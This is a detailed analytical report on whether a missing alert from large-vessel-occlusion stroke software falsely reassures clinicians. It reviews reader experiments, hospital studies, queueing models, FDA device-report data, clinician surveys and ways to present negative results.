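An experiment with mammograms can show that false reassurance happens, but the size of the effect in stroke care could be quite different.

Of the 20 mammograms on which Taib and colleagues' software suspected no cancer, 14 contained one. In Karamchandani and colleagues' hospital network, only one in 74 scans without an alert had a carotid or M1 occlusion. Stroke teams therefore see far fewer misses by the software and have less reason to become suspicious of it. The occlusions they look for are also much rarer than the cancers in the experiment, and people tend to miss more when targets are rare. But a reader who trusts a negative result in the network will usually be right, unlike in the experiment.

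Bernstein and colleagues' experiment is a better model for patients with severe symptoms. Four of the 41 X-rays labelled "Normal" (about 10%) showed cancer, which is close to the 9% chance of an LVO that remains when a patient with an initial 30% chance gets no alert. Like doctors in an emergency department, the radiologists did not know the error rate for negative results.

**Time pressure.** The radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' study often read on days set aside for research or administration, and were probably less tired than on a clinical shift. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested time pressure by asking medical experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The rate was much the same with and without time pressure, but under pressure their estimates in those cases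 were further from the truth. Time pressure in a laboratory is a poor imitation of the pressure in an emergency department, where a doctor may have to leave the scan to attend to someone else.

**Visible symptoms.** Women who attend breast screening usually have no symptoms, and Bernstein and colleagues gave their radiologists no patient histories. A stroke team, by contrast, can see that a patient cannot speak or lift an arm. Such symptoms ought to protect many patients with severe strokes, because they are still there when the software raises no alert. Nagaratnam and colleagues gave clinicians a short description of each patient. The clinicians chose a diagnosis, such as stroke, seizure or migraine, about as accurately with the software as without it (88% and 85%). They may have got most of the information they needed from the descriptions. However, the researchers asked them to decide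 from the images alone whether a large artery was blocked.

Symptoms will protect patients less when they are mild, come and go, or resemble another illness. For example, a basilar occlusion can begin with dizziness. Patients with such symptoms are less likely to have an LVO, so a doctor may more readily accept the absence of an alert.

Most of these experiments tested people working alone, but an emergency doctor, a neurologist and a radiologist may all look at a stroke patient's scan. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reported that when the first opinion on a mammogram was wrong, the odds that a second reader would reach the correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI as if it came from a person. People may be readier to challenge software than a colleague. In a hospital, though, the second doctor may not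 know that software contributed to a colleague's opinion. For example, an emergency doctor who has received no alert may simply tell the neurologist "it doesn't look like an LVO".

In the earlier invented example, clinicians find 90% of LVOs in time without software and 97% when it sends an alert. If the absence of an alert reduced timely detection by 19%, the smallest relative fall in the table of experiments, the software would need a sensitivity above 70% to do more good than harm. With the largest fall, 54%, it would need a sensitivity above 87%. Most products exceed the lower figure for carotid and M1 clots, but several fall short of the higher one. We therefore can't tell from the cancer experiments whether false reassurance is a modest drawback of useful software or outweighs its benefit.

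These experiments also leave out the decision that may matter most in stroke, which is whether to open the scan promptly. Every reader had to look at every image and give an answer, so the experiments could not measure delays in opening the CTA.

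## What happened in hospitals that use the software

Hospitals that install LVO software often start thrombectomy sooner, but the main studies of working stroke services do not show what happened to patients whose occlusions the software missed. Most of these studies included only patients who had a thrombectomy, so they left out anyone whose clot was not found in time.

### The Houston trial

The best evidence on treatment times comes from Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues, who switched on the alerts at four Houston hospitals one after another, in random order except that the academic hospital went last. Staggering the start helps to separate the software's effect from gradual improvements in stroke care. They compared 140 patients treated before the switch with 103 treated after it. After adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity, the time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy fell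 by 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2), from a median of 100 minutes.

Disability after 90 days did not differ significantly. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%. The researchers could not clearly explain the drop, and eleven minutes seems too little to account for it.

All 243 patients had a thrombectomy. A patient whose clot the software missed could still be in the trial if a doctor found it. At least 27 of the 103 patients in the alert period had a clot in M2, the basilar or a posterior cerebral artery, none of which Viz LVO is meant to cover. The trial does not report which patients triggered an alert, so the treatment times of patients the software missed can't be separated from the others.

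The trial left out patients whose clots were found too late to remove, which can make the software look better than it is. Suppose a hospital treats eight patients after 90 minutes each and two patients with hard-to-see clots after 140 minutes each, an average of 100 minutes. It then installs the software and sees ten similar patients. The software misses the two hard-to-see clots, and the doctors, who have received no alert, don't find them in time. The hospital still treats the other eight patients after 90 minutes, so its average falls to 90, although the software has helped nobody and two patients have missed treatment. Nothing suggests that this happened in Houston, but the trial's main result could not have revealed it.

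The trial also excluded 158 patients transferred from other hospitals for thrombectomy, because their route to treatment was different. This was reasonable, but a missing alert could do the most harm at a small hospital, since a doctor there may decide not to transfer the patient.

The app may even have helped some patients whose clots the software missed, because a worried neurologist could use it to view the scan and message the team without an alert. The 11-minute gain reflects the combined effect of alerts, scan viewing and messaging, so part of it may have nothing to do with detection.

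Three other studies have the same gap because they included only treated patients. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 84 thrombectomy patients from before a hospital adopted Viz LVO with 138 from afterwards. One of the researchers works for Viz.ai. The review *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* describes a study by Field and colleagues of 262 thrombectomy patients, in which transfers from smaller hospitals became 37 minutes faster. A San Diego centre reported faster treatment among 82 patients. Another review, *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, notes that most studies measure times like these and that the effect on patients' health remains uncertain.

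### Twenty-three missed occlusions

*Automated large vessel occlusion by artificial intelligence improves stroke workflow metrics* (Dornbos, 2020) reported on 680 suspected strokes at a large American stroke centre and two smaller hospitals that sent patients to it. Neuroradiologists read the scans without knowing the software's results. Of 68 patients with an LVO, Viz.ai's software found 45 and missed 23. Fourteen of the missed clots were far along M2 or at the back of the brain, and nine were elsewhere.

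When the software detected a clot, the stroke team heard about the patient a median of 8 minutes after the CTA, compared with 17 minutes for a comparison group that the abstract doesn't define. That group could be the 23 patients whose clots the software missed, or it could be the 36 patients from the six months before the hospitals had the software, all of whom went on to thrombectomy.

The journal article that followed gives different figures, 7 minutes against 26, and compares 45 patients identified by the software with 59 identified by "usual care". The 23 missed patients and the 36 earlier ones add up to 59, so the comparison group very probably combines patients whose clots the software missed with earlier patients it had no chance to detect. The match isn't proof, because the two accounts give different numbers of thrombectomies. But if the groups were combined, neither 17 nor 26 minutes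 is the waiting time of the missed patients alone.

Even a separate figure for those 23 would not show that the software delayed their care, because a team that gets an automatic alert will hear sooner than one that waits for a person to find the clot. To detect harm, we would have to know whether the missed patients waited longer than they would have without the software. The 36 earlier patients are a better starting point for that comparison, but many of them presumably had clots that the software would have found easily.

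### Faster reports, unchanged treatment

A stroke centre in Orange, California, compared 439 CTAs from before it installed RAPID LVO with 321 from afterwards, including patients whether or not they had treatment. The average time until a radiologist's findings reached the clinicians fell from 31 minutes to 22. Most of the gain came from residents (doctors in training), whose average fell from 32 minutes to 20. More senior radiologists did not become significantly faster.

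Times from arrival to treatment did not change. The centre's stroke team accompanies patients to the scanner and often reads the images there, before any notification arrives. This probably explains why faster reports did not shorten the time to treatment, and it should also protect patients when no alert comes.

The software missed two of the 47 occlusions that the researchers counted, and they do not say what happened to those two patients. The product does not cover M2 or the arteries at the back of the brain, so when it raised no alert for a clot there, the researchers counted that as a correct negative. Other patients may therefore have had a blocked artery and no alert.

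After adjustment for other differences, patients in the later period scored about four points worse at discharge on a standard scale of stroke severity. Two missed clots could hardly have caused that difference. The later period included a peak in COVID-19 admissions, and the two groups may have differed in ways the adjustment did not capture.

The residents' average report time for patients without an LVO fell from 32 minutes to 22, although most of these scans would not have triggered an alert. Perhaps the residents opened scans sooner because the whole service had sped up. But they may also have searched for less time once they saw that the software had found nothing, and the researchers suggest that less experienced readers may rely more on the tool. Nobody compared the accuracy of the residents' reports before and after, so we can't tell whether the extra minutes had been useful for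 checking the scans.

The analysis also excluded reports that took more than three hours, on the assumption that technical or organisational errors caused these delays. That was probably true of some, but the cutoff would also have excluded any unflagged scan that a resident left unread for several hours overnight.

### Fewer acceptances for thrombectomy

Much larger numbers come from an American company whose neurologists assess stroke patients by video. The company analysed 14,116 consultations over four months at 76 hospitals with Viz.ai's software and 90 without it. The same group of neurologists worked with both kinds of hospital, which strengthens the comparison. The median time from arrival to the first conversation with a thrombectomy specialist was 50 minutes with the software and 89.5 minutes without it.

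One result went the other way. At hospitals that do not perform thrombectomy, specialists accepted a smaller share of patients with a suspected LVO where the software was in use (93 of 260, or 36%) than where it wasn't (88 of 189, or 47%). A possible explanation is that missing alerts wrongly reassured doctors.

False reassurance probably explains little of this result, because the percentages cover only patients whom the neurologist already suspected of having an LVO. A patient whom everyone dismissed because no alert came would not be among the 260. False reassurance could still play a part if a specialist doubted the neurologist's reading because the software had found nothing, but the data do not show which patients triggered an alert.

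Other explanations fit at least as well. The researchers suggest that specialists could see the scans well enough on their phones to turn down patients whom a transfer would not have helped. The software may also have prompted neurologists to call about more doubtful cases. Neurologists suspected an LVO in 4.5% of consultations at these hospitals with the software and 3.8% without it, while the share of all consultations that ended in acceptance was nearly the same (1.6% and 1.8%). The specialists may therefore have been accepting about as many patients as they would have without the software, but from a larger group of suspected cases. The hospitals may also have differed in ways unrelated to the software.

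The result could also be due to chance. The paper gives a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference between 36% and 47%, but an ordinary comparison of the two proportions gives about 0.02. Across all hospitals, where the rates were 42% and 50%, the same comparison gives about 0.06. The lead researcher owns a stake in Viz.ai, though this result does not favor the company's product.

### An accurate tool that radiologists disliked

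Radiologists do not always trust the software, and one hospital removed it after less than a month. *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, 2025) reports that 48 emergency patients had a CTA for a suspected LVO there in September 2021. Two had an LVO, and the software found both. Its specificity was 92%, as good as the maker had promised. But two-thirds of its alerts were false, which implies four out of six, and the radiologists concluded that it was inaccurate.

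The radiologists' expectations came from the maker's tests, in which 45% to 62% of patients had an occlusion and at least 95% of alerts were correct. At this hospital, only 4% of patients had one. When occlusions are this rare, even a small rate of false alarms can produce more false alerts than true ones. Scaringi and colleagues recommend telling radiologists how many false alerts to expect at their own hospital.

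These radiologists considered the software unreliable, but they could have distrusted its alerts and still been reassured when it raised none. They had seen four false alerts and no missed clots. None of the roughly 42 scans without an alert had an LVO, so their experience gave them no reason to doubt a negative result. A radiologist could reasonably have concluded that the software raised alerts too readily and that a scan without an alert must be clear.

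That would have been a rash conclusion, because finding two clots out of two is compatible with a true sensitivity from about 16% to 100%. The study did not examine how the radiologists read the scans that triggered no alert. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment with the simulated gauge, false alarms made students check more for themselves, so distrust of the alerts could also have protected patients.

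### Waiting behind the flagged scans

A patient whose occlusion the software misses can wait longer even if every doctor ignores the absence of an alert, because moving flagged scans to the front of the radiologist's queue pushes the others back. FDA researchers calculated the size of this delay using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*). In their model, the radiologist reads all flagged scans before any unflagged one, and interrupts the reading of an unflagged scan when a flagged one arrives.

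In the simplest version, one radiologist takes an average of *s* minutes over each scan and is busy for a share *ρ* of the time. Scans arrive at random. Without software, the average wait is

*W* = *s* × *ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*).

If the software flags a share *f* of the scans, the flagged ones wait only for each other:

*W*(flagged) = *s* × *fρ* ÷ (1 − *fρ*).

Reordering the queue doesn't change the average wait over all scans, provided that both groups take equally long to read. The unflagged scans must therefore absorb all the time that the flagged ones save:

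*W*(unflagged) = [*W* − *f* × *W*(flagged)] ÷ (1 − *f*).

Thompson and colleagues considered a radiologist who takes 10 minutes per scan and is busy 80% of the time. One patient in ten has the disease, and the software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%. It then flags 19.4% of the scans, and the formulas give these average waits:

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
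| Flagged scans | 40 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Unflagged scans, including missed occlusions | 40 minutes | 49 minutes |
| All patients with the disease | 40 minutes | 4 minutes |

The average patient with the disease gains about 36 minutes, while a patient whom the software misses loses about nine. (The paper also mentions a saving of "about an hour" at this level of activity, but nobody can save an hour from a wait of 40 minutes.) Unlike the hospital studies, this average does include the missed patients. It weights the two waits by the software's sensitivity:

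average wait with the disease = *Se* × *W*(flagged) + (1 − *Se*) × *W*(unflagged).

The researchers used an estimate that 3.9% of stroke patients end up less disabled for every 15 minutes saved. By that estimate, a nine-minute delay would leave about 2% of missed patients more disabled. The harm per patient is small, but it would occur even if nobody made a mistake.

The delay grows quickly in an overstretched department. If the radiologist is busy 90% of the time, the average unflagged scan waits about 21 minutes longer than it would without the software. The published version of the analysis, *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, concludes that triage software helps most in busy, short-staffed departments. A missed patient also loses the most time in those departments.

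Hospitals increasingly run several triage programs at once. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to this situation, using the average accuracy of 12 LVO products and a reading time of 30 minutes. It estimated how LVO software affects waits for patients with a subdural haemorrhage, a bleed under the skull that the software isn't designed to detect. With the software set to save the most time for LVO patients, patients with a bleed waited up to 15 minutes longer in the model. With very many false alerts, the extra wait rose to about 50 minutes.

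In the model, a missed LVO has the same low priority as those bleeds and waits just as long. Under the researchers' default settings, the formulas above give an extra wait of about 7 minutes if the hospital has only LVO software. If the hospital adds a program that flags bleeds, the extra wait rises to about 34 minutes, because the missed LVO now waits behind flagged scans of both kinds. Adding the bleed software could therefore make a missed LVO more dangerous.

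Real stroke services may not behave like this, because the model starts from a queue in which radiologists read scans in order of arrival. Many hospitals give every suspected stroke priority, and a worried doctor can phone to ask for an immediate reading. In Orange, reports on patients without an LVO became faster after the software arrived, whereas the queue effect alone would have slowed them. The model has had some success with software that flags clots in the lungs. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) compared the model's predictions with hospital data and found that the time saved varied with the radiologists' workflow, much as predicted.

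### The software as a backstop

Supporters see the software as protection for patients whom busy staff would otherwise overlook. Morey, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-World Experience with Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage*, call Viz LVO "a failsafe to ensure that no LVO is left behind". They studied 55 patients transferred from other hospitals for thrombectomy. The median time from arrival at the first hospital to notification of the thrombectomy team was 25 minutes with the software and 40 minutes without it. The times also varied less with the software, which matters because patients who wait far longer than average are most at risk.

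The software could plausibly serve as a backstop, since in the Swedish accuracy study it found occlusions that radiologists had missed. An alert can only help such a patient, provided that somebody acts on it. But Morey and colleagues studied only people who reached thrombectomy, so their data cannot rule out that some patients who needed the procedure never got it.

If the software often flagged LVOs that clinicians would otherwise miss, hospitals that use it should find more of them. In the telemedicine company's data, neurologists identified an LVO in 12.7% of patients who had detailed imaging of the arteries at hospitals with the software and in 11.2% at hospitals without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At hospitals that can perform thrombectomy, the counts in the paper's table give 14% with the software and 16% without it. The paper reports these rates as 7.1% and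 0.7% because of an arithmetical mistake.

These figures don't rule out a benefit from using the software as a backstop, because a neurologist in this service urgently examined every scan, leaving less for the software to catch. The benefit may be greater in a small hospital at night. But any benefit would be smaller if clinicians looked less carefully because they expected the software to catch what they missed.

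### How to measure the harm

To measure the harm from false reassurance, researchers would have to compare occlusions that the software missed with similar occlusions in patients whose doctors had no software. They would record how long clinicians took to recognise the clot, and whether and when the patient was treated.

Researchers cannot tell whether a missing alert delays diagnosis by comparing clots the software missed with clots it detected in the same hospital, because doctors would probably take longer to find many of the missed ones anyway. Comparing a hospital before and after it buys the software would answer the question only if researchers could identify which of the earlier clots the software would have missed.

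Researchers can run the software in the background without showing anyone the results. The Houston trial came close to this, because its hospitals sent scans to the software from the beginning of the study but received no alerts until each hospital's start date. If the software's results from that period survive and cover enough patients, researchers could identify the clots it would have missed before the start date and compare them with those it missed afterwards.

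If the software missed a quarter of the clots, there would be about 35 such patients before and 26 after. If treatment times varied as much as they did in the trial, a comparison of that size could probably detect an average delay of 20 minutes or more. The comparison would still leave out everyone who never had a thrombectomy.

To include patients whose clots were missed by both doctors and software, a new study would need neuroradiologists to re-read every CTA without knowing the software's result, even scans on which nobody had suspected a clot. Scans for which the software gave no result should count as misses. The main outcome should be the share of patients whose clot somebody recognised in time to treat it, rather than the average delay among those treated. Recording when the radiologist opened the scan would also help. A late opening could come from the queue or a lack of urgency,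 while a long gap between opening the scan and recognising the clot would point to a less careful reading.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose doctors recognise 90% of these clots in time without alerts, but only 70% with the software in use. About 60 missed clots in each group would usually be enough to detect that drop. At the rate of missed clots that Karamchandani and colleagues found for the carotid and M1, each group would need roughly 4,800 CTAs. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% would take about 200 missed clots and 16,000 CTAs per group.

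A large hospital network could collect that many, but many networks already use the software and may not want to switch it off. The Houston researchers were reluctant to withhold it for long, partly because the FDA had cleared it and Medicare was paying extra for its use. It would be easiest to start with a network that has not yet bought the software and is willing to run it in the background for some months before turning the alerts on.

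## Incident reports, case reports and surveys

Hospitals and manufacturers report harm from medical devices to the FDA, so these reports could reveal a case where the lack of an alert misled a stroke team, without a study of thousands of scans. Published analyses of the reports describe no such case. This is only weak evidence that the problem is rare, because few people would think to report a missed stroke as a device problem.

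### What the FDA's database contains

The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries they suspect a device played a part in. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could kill or seriously injure someone if they happened again. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily, and the FDA asked clinicians to do so in its 2022 letter about LVO software.

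Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. The reports date from 2015 to October 2021, and 16% of them described actual harm. None involved an LVO detector, although the researchers had included these products in their search and they had been on sale for more than three years by October 2021.

Most of the reports did not involve a wrong interpretation. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of them, usually because of a mechanical problem, such as a part that moved unexpectedly or a scan that stopped halfway. The researchers attributed 248 reports to the device and 18 to how someone used it. Use problems were about four times as likely to involve harm to a patient (10 of 18, or 56%) as device problems (33 of 248, or 13%).

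Trusting a missing alert too much would be a problem of use. But the ratio doesn't show that misuse is four times as dangerous as a faulty device, because a manufacturer may have to report a broken part even if nobody was hurt, while someone who misreads an output may report it only after an injury.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two concerned triage software, one a malfunction and the other an injury. The published table does not name the products or the conditions they were meant to detect, and the class includes much more than LVO detectors. The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page lists 65 clearances in this class from 21 companies, including Viz.ai, Brainomix and the maker of Rapid.

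Babic and colleagues found only two reports for this whole class of software, too few to reflect how often it misses something. In the single hospital network that Karamchandani and colleagues studied, Viz.ai's software missed 48 occlusions of the internal carotid or M1.

By August 2024, only 52 of 903 authorised AI devices had any reports in MAUDE, according to Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Manufacturers had recalled 12% of the devices that combine software with hardware, but only 2% of the standalone programs; hardware can fail in more ways, and its failures are easier to see.

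The existing reports contain little information about the part AI played. None of the 943 that Babic and colleagues examined gave the event's location, and 73% did not state whether the reporter was a health professional. Both reports filed as deaths described deaths that the reporter did not attribute to the device. Sebin and Karaman Sebin add that the database does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a rate from the number of reports. According to AuntMinnie, the FDA launched a single platform in March 2026 for analysing such reports across all the products it regulates. This may make the reports easier to search, but events that nobody reported will still be missing.

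### A normal rhythm during a heart attack

The closest parallel to misreading a missing alert comes from people who tested themselves at home. Six of the 266 reports concerned an over-the-counter electrocardiogram (ECG) device, which records the heart's electrical activity and detects several kinds of irregular heartbeat. Five of the six came from users who had a heart attack while the device displayed "normal sinus rhythm", meaning that the heartbeat was regular and started in the usual place.

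In a heart attack, a blocked artery deprives part of the heart muscle of blood. The heartbeat can stay regular while this happens, so the device's rhythm readings may all have been correct. But the users treated those readings as a check for any heart problem.

One user, who had a complete blockage of one of the main arteries of the heart, put off seeking emergency care and later complained that the device "said nothing was wrong". The user blamed the delay on the device and thought it had probably made the damage worse. Another user got the same result but called an ambulance two minutes later. A third also sought help without delay, a fourth may have delayed, and it is unclear from the fifth report whether the user delayed. The manufacturer attributed all five events to user error, because the labelling states that the device does not detect heart attacks.

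Viz LVO doesn't cover the basilar artery, so a stroke team would make the same mistake if it took the lack of an alert to mean that no large artery is blocked.

The parallel is imperfect, mainly because the ECG users were patients. A stroke specialist ought to know that a clot can lie outside the area the software analyzes, and can open the scan to check. The ECG device also displayed an explicit result, which is more like "no LVO detected" than a missing alert. It could not detect heart attacks at all, whereas LVO software detects most of the clots it is built to find. A doctor who gives some weight to a missing alert is therefore more reasonable than the ECG users were.

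Babic and colleagues describe a hospital patient who had a negative result in January 2019 from HeartFlow, which uses a CT scan to assess blood flow in the arteries of the heart. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and another CT scan showed that the first result was wrong. Doctors then urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation. The manufacturer investigated and attributed the error to an analyst, not the software. It is unclear from the published account whether the negative result had stopped anyone from looking further, but the case shows that a false negative can reach the database when a later test contradicts a written result.

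### From a missed clot to a device report

Suppose the 70-year-old woman with the limp arm has a blocked M1, the software raises no alert, and a neuroradiologist finds the clot the next morning. The hospital will probably review the case as a reading error. It becomes a device report only if somebody checks what the software did with her scan, suspects the missing alert influenced a colleague, and thinks the FDA should know.

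A single missed occlusion doesn't show that the product is faulty, because even a good detector working exactly as labelled misses some. Babic and colleagues make the same point about a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease the patient turns out not to have. One in five such patients should be free of the disease, so only results from many patients can reveal a fault. They suggest that manufacturers send regulators quarterly updates on how their products perform and where hospitals use them. These updates could reveal that a detector had begun to miss more clots, but they wouldn't show whether doctors had begun to trust it too much.

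The American rules do not exclude a case like hers, since a reportable event can involve user error. But the FDA authorised LVO software on the understanding that clinicians would read every scan as usual. When that reading comes late or misses the clot, it is natural to conclude that the clinician failed.

It would also be hard to show that the missing alert had influenced anyone. The emergency doctor is unlikely to have written "no alert, so LVO unlikely" in the notes, and may not have been aware of thinking it. Nor does anyone using LVO software know that an alert was due until somebody finds the clot. By contrast, two of the reports that Babic and colleagues examined concerned a hospital monitoring system that had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, and users could report those failures because they knew that an alert was due.

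Errors are easier to trace when the software produces written output. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of a language model that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan clinics. Reviewers judged its advice actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 consultations and found that 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. They could trace the advice by comparing the software's text with the notes, but when stroke-detection software raises no alert, there is no text to compare.

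Clinicians may also not know that they can report such a case, or how. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Radiology, cites a survey in which only 29% of respondents who used AI devices, and 10% of those who did not, felt familiar with the rules on medical devices and on monitoring them after sale.

British guidance gives hospitals a clearer reason to report. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) defines an adverse incident as an event that caused or almost caused an injury, or that affected the treatment or diagnosis a person could receive. A delayed diagnosis would qualify even if the software had worked as designed. The College also wants departments to check that staff use each product as intended and that it processes all relevant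 scans. The second check would reveal scans that never reached the software.

The Royal College of Radiologists also advises departments to track how often clinicians and the software disagree, but this would work less well here. A doctor who is wrongly reassured agrees with the software, so the case would count as a success until somebody compared the doctor's and the software's conclusions with the patient's eventual diagnosis. The College recommends regular audits of that kind where possible, and they are much more likely to find such patients.

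### What a lawsuit or an inquest could add

A court or a coroner can ask about details that a device report leaves out, such as when the doctor opened the scan, what had appeared on the phone by then, and why the team stopped considering an LVO. The answers could establish that a missing alert had contributed to one patient's death or disability. But because most medical errors never lead to a lawsuit or an inquest, such cases would not show how often this happens, and a lack of them would not show that the software was harmless.

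Lawsuits over another product show how hard it is to prove what AI contributed to an injury. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes two people who sued in Texas after having strokes, alleging that AI in TruDi, a surgical navigation system, contributed to their injuries. One plaintiff argues that the product was safer before the manufacturer added AI. Reuters could not verify the allegations. TruDi's current owner responded that FDA reports show only that the system was in use during an operation in which something went wrong.

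A patient with a missed LVO would find it even harder to win a lawsuit, because the stroke had begun before the patient arrived and the complaint would be about an alert that the software did not send. The patient's lawyers would have to show that the doctor would have found the clot in time without the software.

### What clinicians think a negative means

The most direct survey question concerns software that detects bleeding in the brain. Del Gaizo (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists in a national American network that reads scans remotely. Four of them (6%) agreed that they tended to scrutinise a scan less thoroughly when the AI had labelled it negative. None of the 23 neuroradiologists surveyed agreed, but with so few people the true share of neuroradiologists who do this could be as high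 as about 14%.

The answers probably understate the effect, because people are poor judges of their own vigilance. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, readers missed far more cancers when the software had missed them too, yet their eye movements hardly changed, so most of them could honestly have denied looking less thoroughly. The question also doesn't cover radiologists who look just as hard but dismiss doubtful findings more readily.

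In the same survey, only 3% of the radiologists trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, while 51% trusted it when it agreed. These answers are less reassuring than they sound, because a false negative conflicts only with the impression of a reader who has already noticed the bleed. If the reader has overlooked it, the negative result matches their first impression, and about half of these radiologists trusted the AI in that situation.

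Only 43% of these radiologists agreed that the software rarely missed important bleeds, and 18% thought its false alarms were acceptably rare. Like the radiologists in Scaringi and colleagues' study, they may have been less easily reassured by a product they distrusted. But 32% felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI, which might make some of them reluctant to report a bleed it had not flagged.

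The survey also covered only radiologists, who have to report every scan whatever the software finds. An emergency doctor or neurologist using the phone app can decide how urgently to look at a scan. Researchers can't be sure whom to survey because, as Aziz (2025) remarks in *Automated Vessel Occlusion Software in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, there is a surprising lack of information about who uses the software.

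Vivek Bansal, a neuroradiologist quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, thought any over-reliance probably came from teams trying to do the right thing in very little time. He said the specialists who treat strokes know the brain's arteries well but may not examine the CT images as closely as the images they take in the operating suite. To find a clot in a small branch, a doctor has to scroll through the slices and trace each vessel, which is hard to do on a smartphone in a bright room. This is one radiologist's opinion of his colleagues, and practice varies. The stroke team in Orange, for example, reads images at the scanner.

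AuntMinnieEurope describes a survey of 133 radiologists and neurologists in which half preferred AI as a "first reader" that highlights abnormalities for the radiologist. A radiologist who works this way will know before starting to search the scan if the software has highlighted nothing.

Researchers could test how a missing alert affects a stroke team's decisions by describing the same patient to two groups of doctors. They would tell one group that the software had raised no alert and the other that the hospital had no software, then ask both how soon they would open the CTA and whether they would wait for the radiologist's report. A difference between the groups would reveal an influence that the doctors might not notice in themselves, although their answers could differ from what they do on a night shift.

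A recent survey in New Zealand suggests that such an experiment would be most useful in rural hospitals at night. Hornblow, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence assisted imaging interpretation in acute stroke*, analysed 51 responses from clinicians at hospitals that treat stroke. Nearly all who answered the relevant questions expected AI to improve outcomes for rural patients (98%) and to reduce delays outside normal hours (95%). They may well be right, since an alert helps most where no specialist is available to read the scan, but in a rural hospital at night there is also nobody on hand to notice a clot that the software has missed.

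## Ways to present a negative so that it is not taken as a diagnosis

The most promising safeguard is a rule that when a patient has severe symptoms but the software raises no alert, an expert reads the CTA immediately. This protects the patient even if the doctor trusts the software too much. Better wording can correct misunderstandings about what the software checks, but experiments give little reason to think it makes people search more carefully. The participants in those experiments included veterinary radiologists, engineering students and mock jurors, so a stroke service that adopts any of these safeguards should test it on its own staff.

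| Safeguard | Mistake it targets | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the arteries checked | Taking "no M1 clot" for "no clot" | Observation of eye doctors |
| A separate "not analysed" status | Taking a failed analysis for a negative | Experiment with hospital clinicians, not on stroke |
| Stating the error rate | Overestimating the software | Experiment with mock jurors |
| Practice on the software's failures | Looking less carefully | Experiment with engineering students |
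| A first reading before the output appears | Looking less carefully | Experiments with veterinary and breast radiologists |
| Immediate expert reading for severe symptoms | Waiting, or dropping the diagnosis | Calculation from accuracy studies |
| Regular audit | Failing to notice missed clots | Counts of misses, not of changed behaviour |

### What to show when the software finds nothing

The simplest design is to show nothing when the software finds no occlusion. A blank screen gives doctors nothing to copy into the notes and avoids the harm a written verdict can do. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, radiologists missed many more lung cancers after reading a false "Normal" label. But the screen would also be blank if the software never received the scan, and doctors couldn't tell the difference.

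Under IHE's *Radiology Technical Framework Supplement* (2022), a standard for storing AI results so that any hospital's viewer can display them, software should record negative results too. The standard's code for a negative means "clinical finding not suspected", which suits triage software better than "absent" would.

The standard also covers analyses that failed, never ran or stopped partway, but it classes the failed and unattempted ones as workflow information, which systems usually don't keep for long. A viewer could therefore follow the standard and still show nothing for a patient whose analysis failed. A hospital that wants to see failures has to ask for that when it buys the software.

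A bare negative can also be a problem, because clinicians may spend less time on the image. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) describes this among ophthalmologists at a Danish hospital who used AI to screen diabetic patients for eye damage. The software coloured each image green, yellow or red according to how many small lesions it had found. When all of a patient's images were green, the doctors spent about 5 seconds on each instead of 15. One doctor said the colours didn't matter, except that he went quickly through an all-green set. Another recalled a green image that contained a large tumour. The software looked for only two kinds of lesion, neither of them tumours.

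LVO products differ in coverage too. Innolitics' *Brainomix 360 Triage LVO* describes a product that checks only M1 and the end of the internal carotid. A Siemens product, described in a filing reproduced by Innolitics (2025), also covers M2 but is not meant for patients with old strokes, brain tumours or metal in the head. A doctor who moves between hospitals can't be expected to remember all this, and a list of the arteries checked takes only one line on the screen.

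Whether the negative goes into the patient's record may also matter. The radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' study missed 33% of the cancers that the AI had labeled "Normal" when they believed its result would stay in the record, and 27% when they believed it would not. With only 20 readings in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, a hospital could keep negatives out of the record and store them in a separate log for audit.

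The radiologists missed fewer of these cancers (21%) when the AI drew boxes around suspicious areas on other images. But that session always came last, after they had read the same X-rays three times, so practice may explain the improvement. The FDA also does not allow triage software to mark the image, so it could not use boxes.

### When the software has no answer

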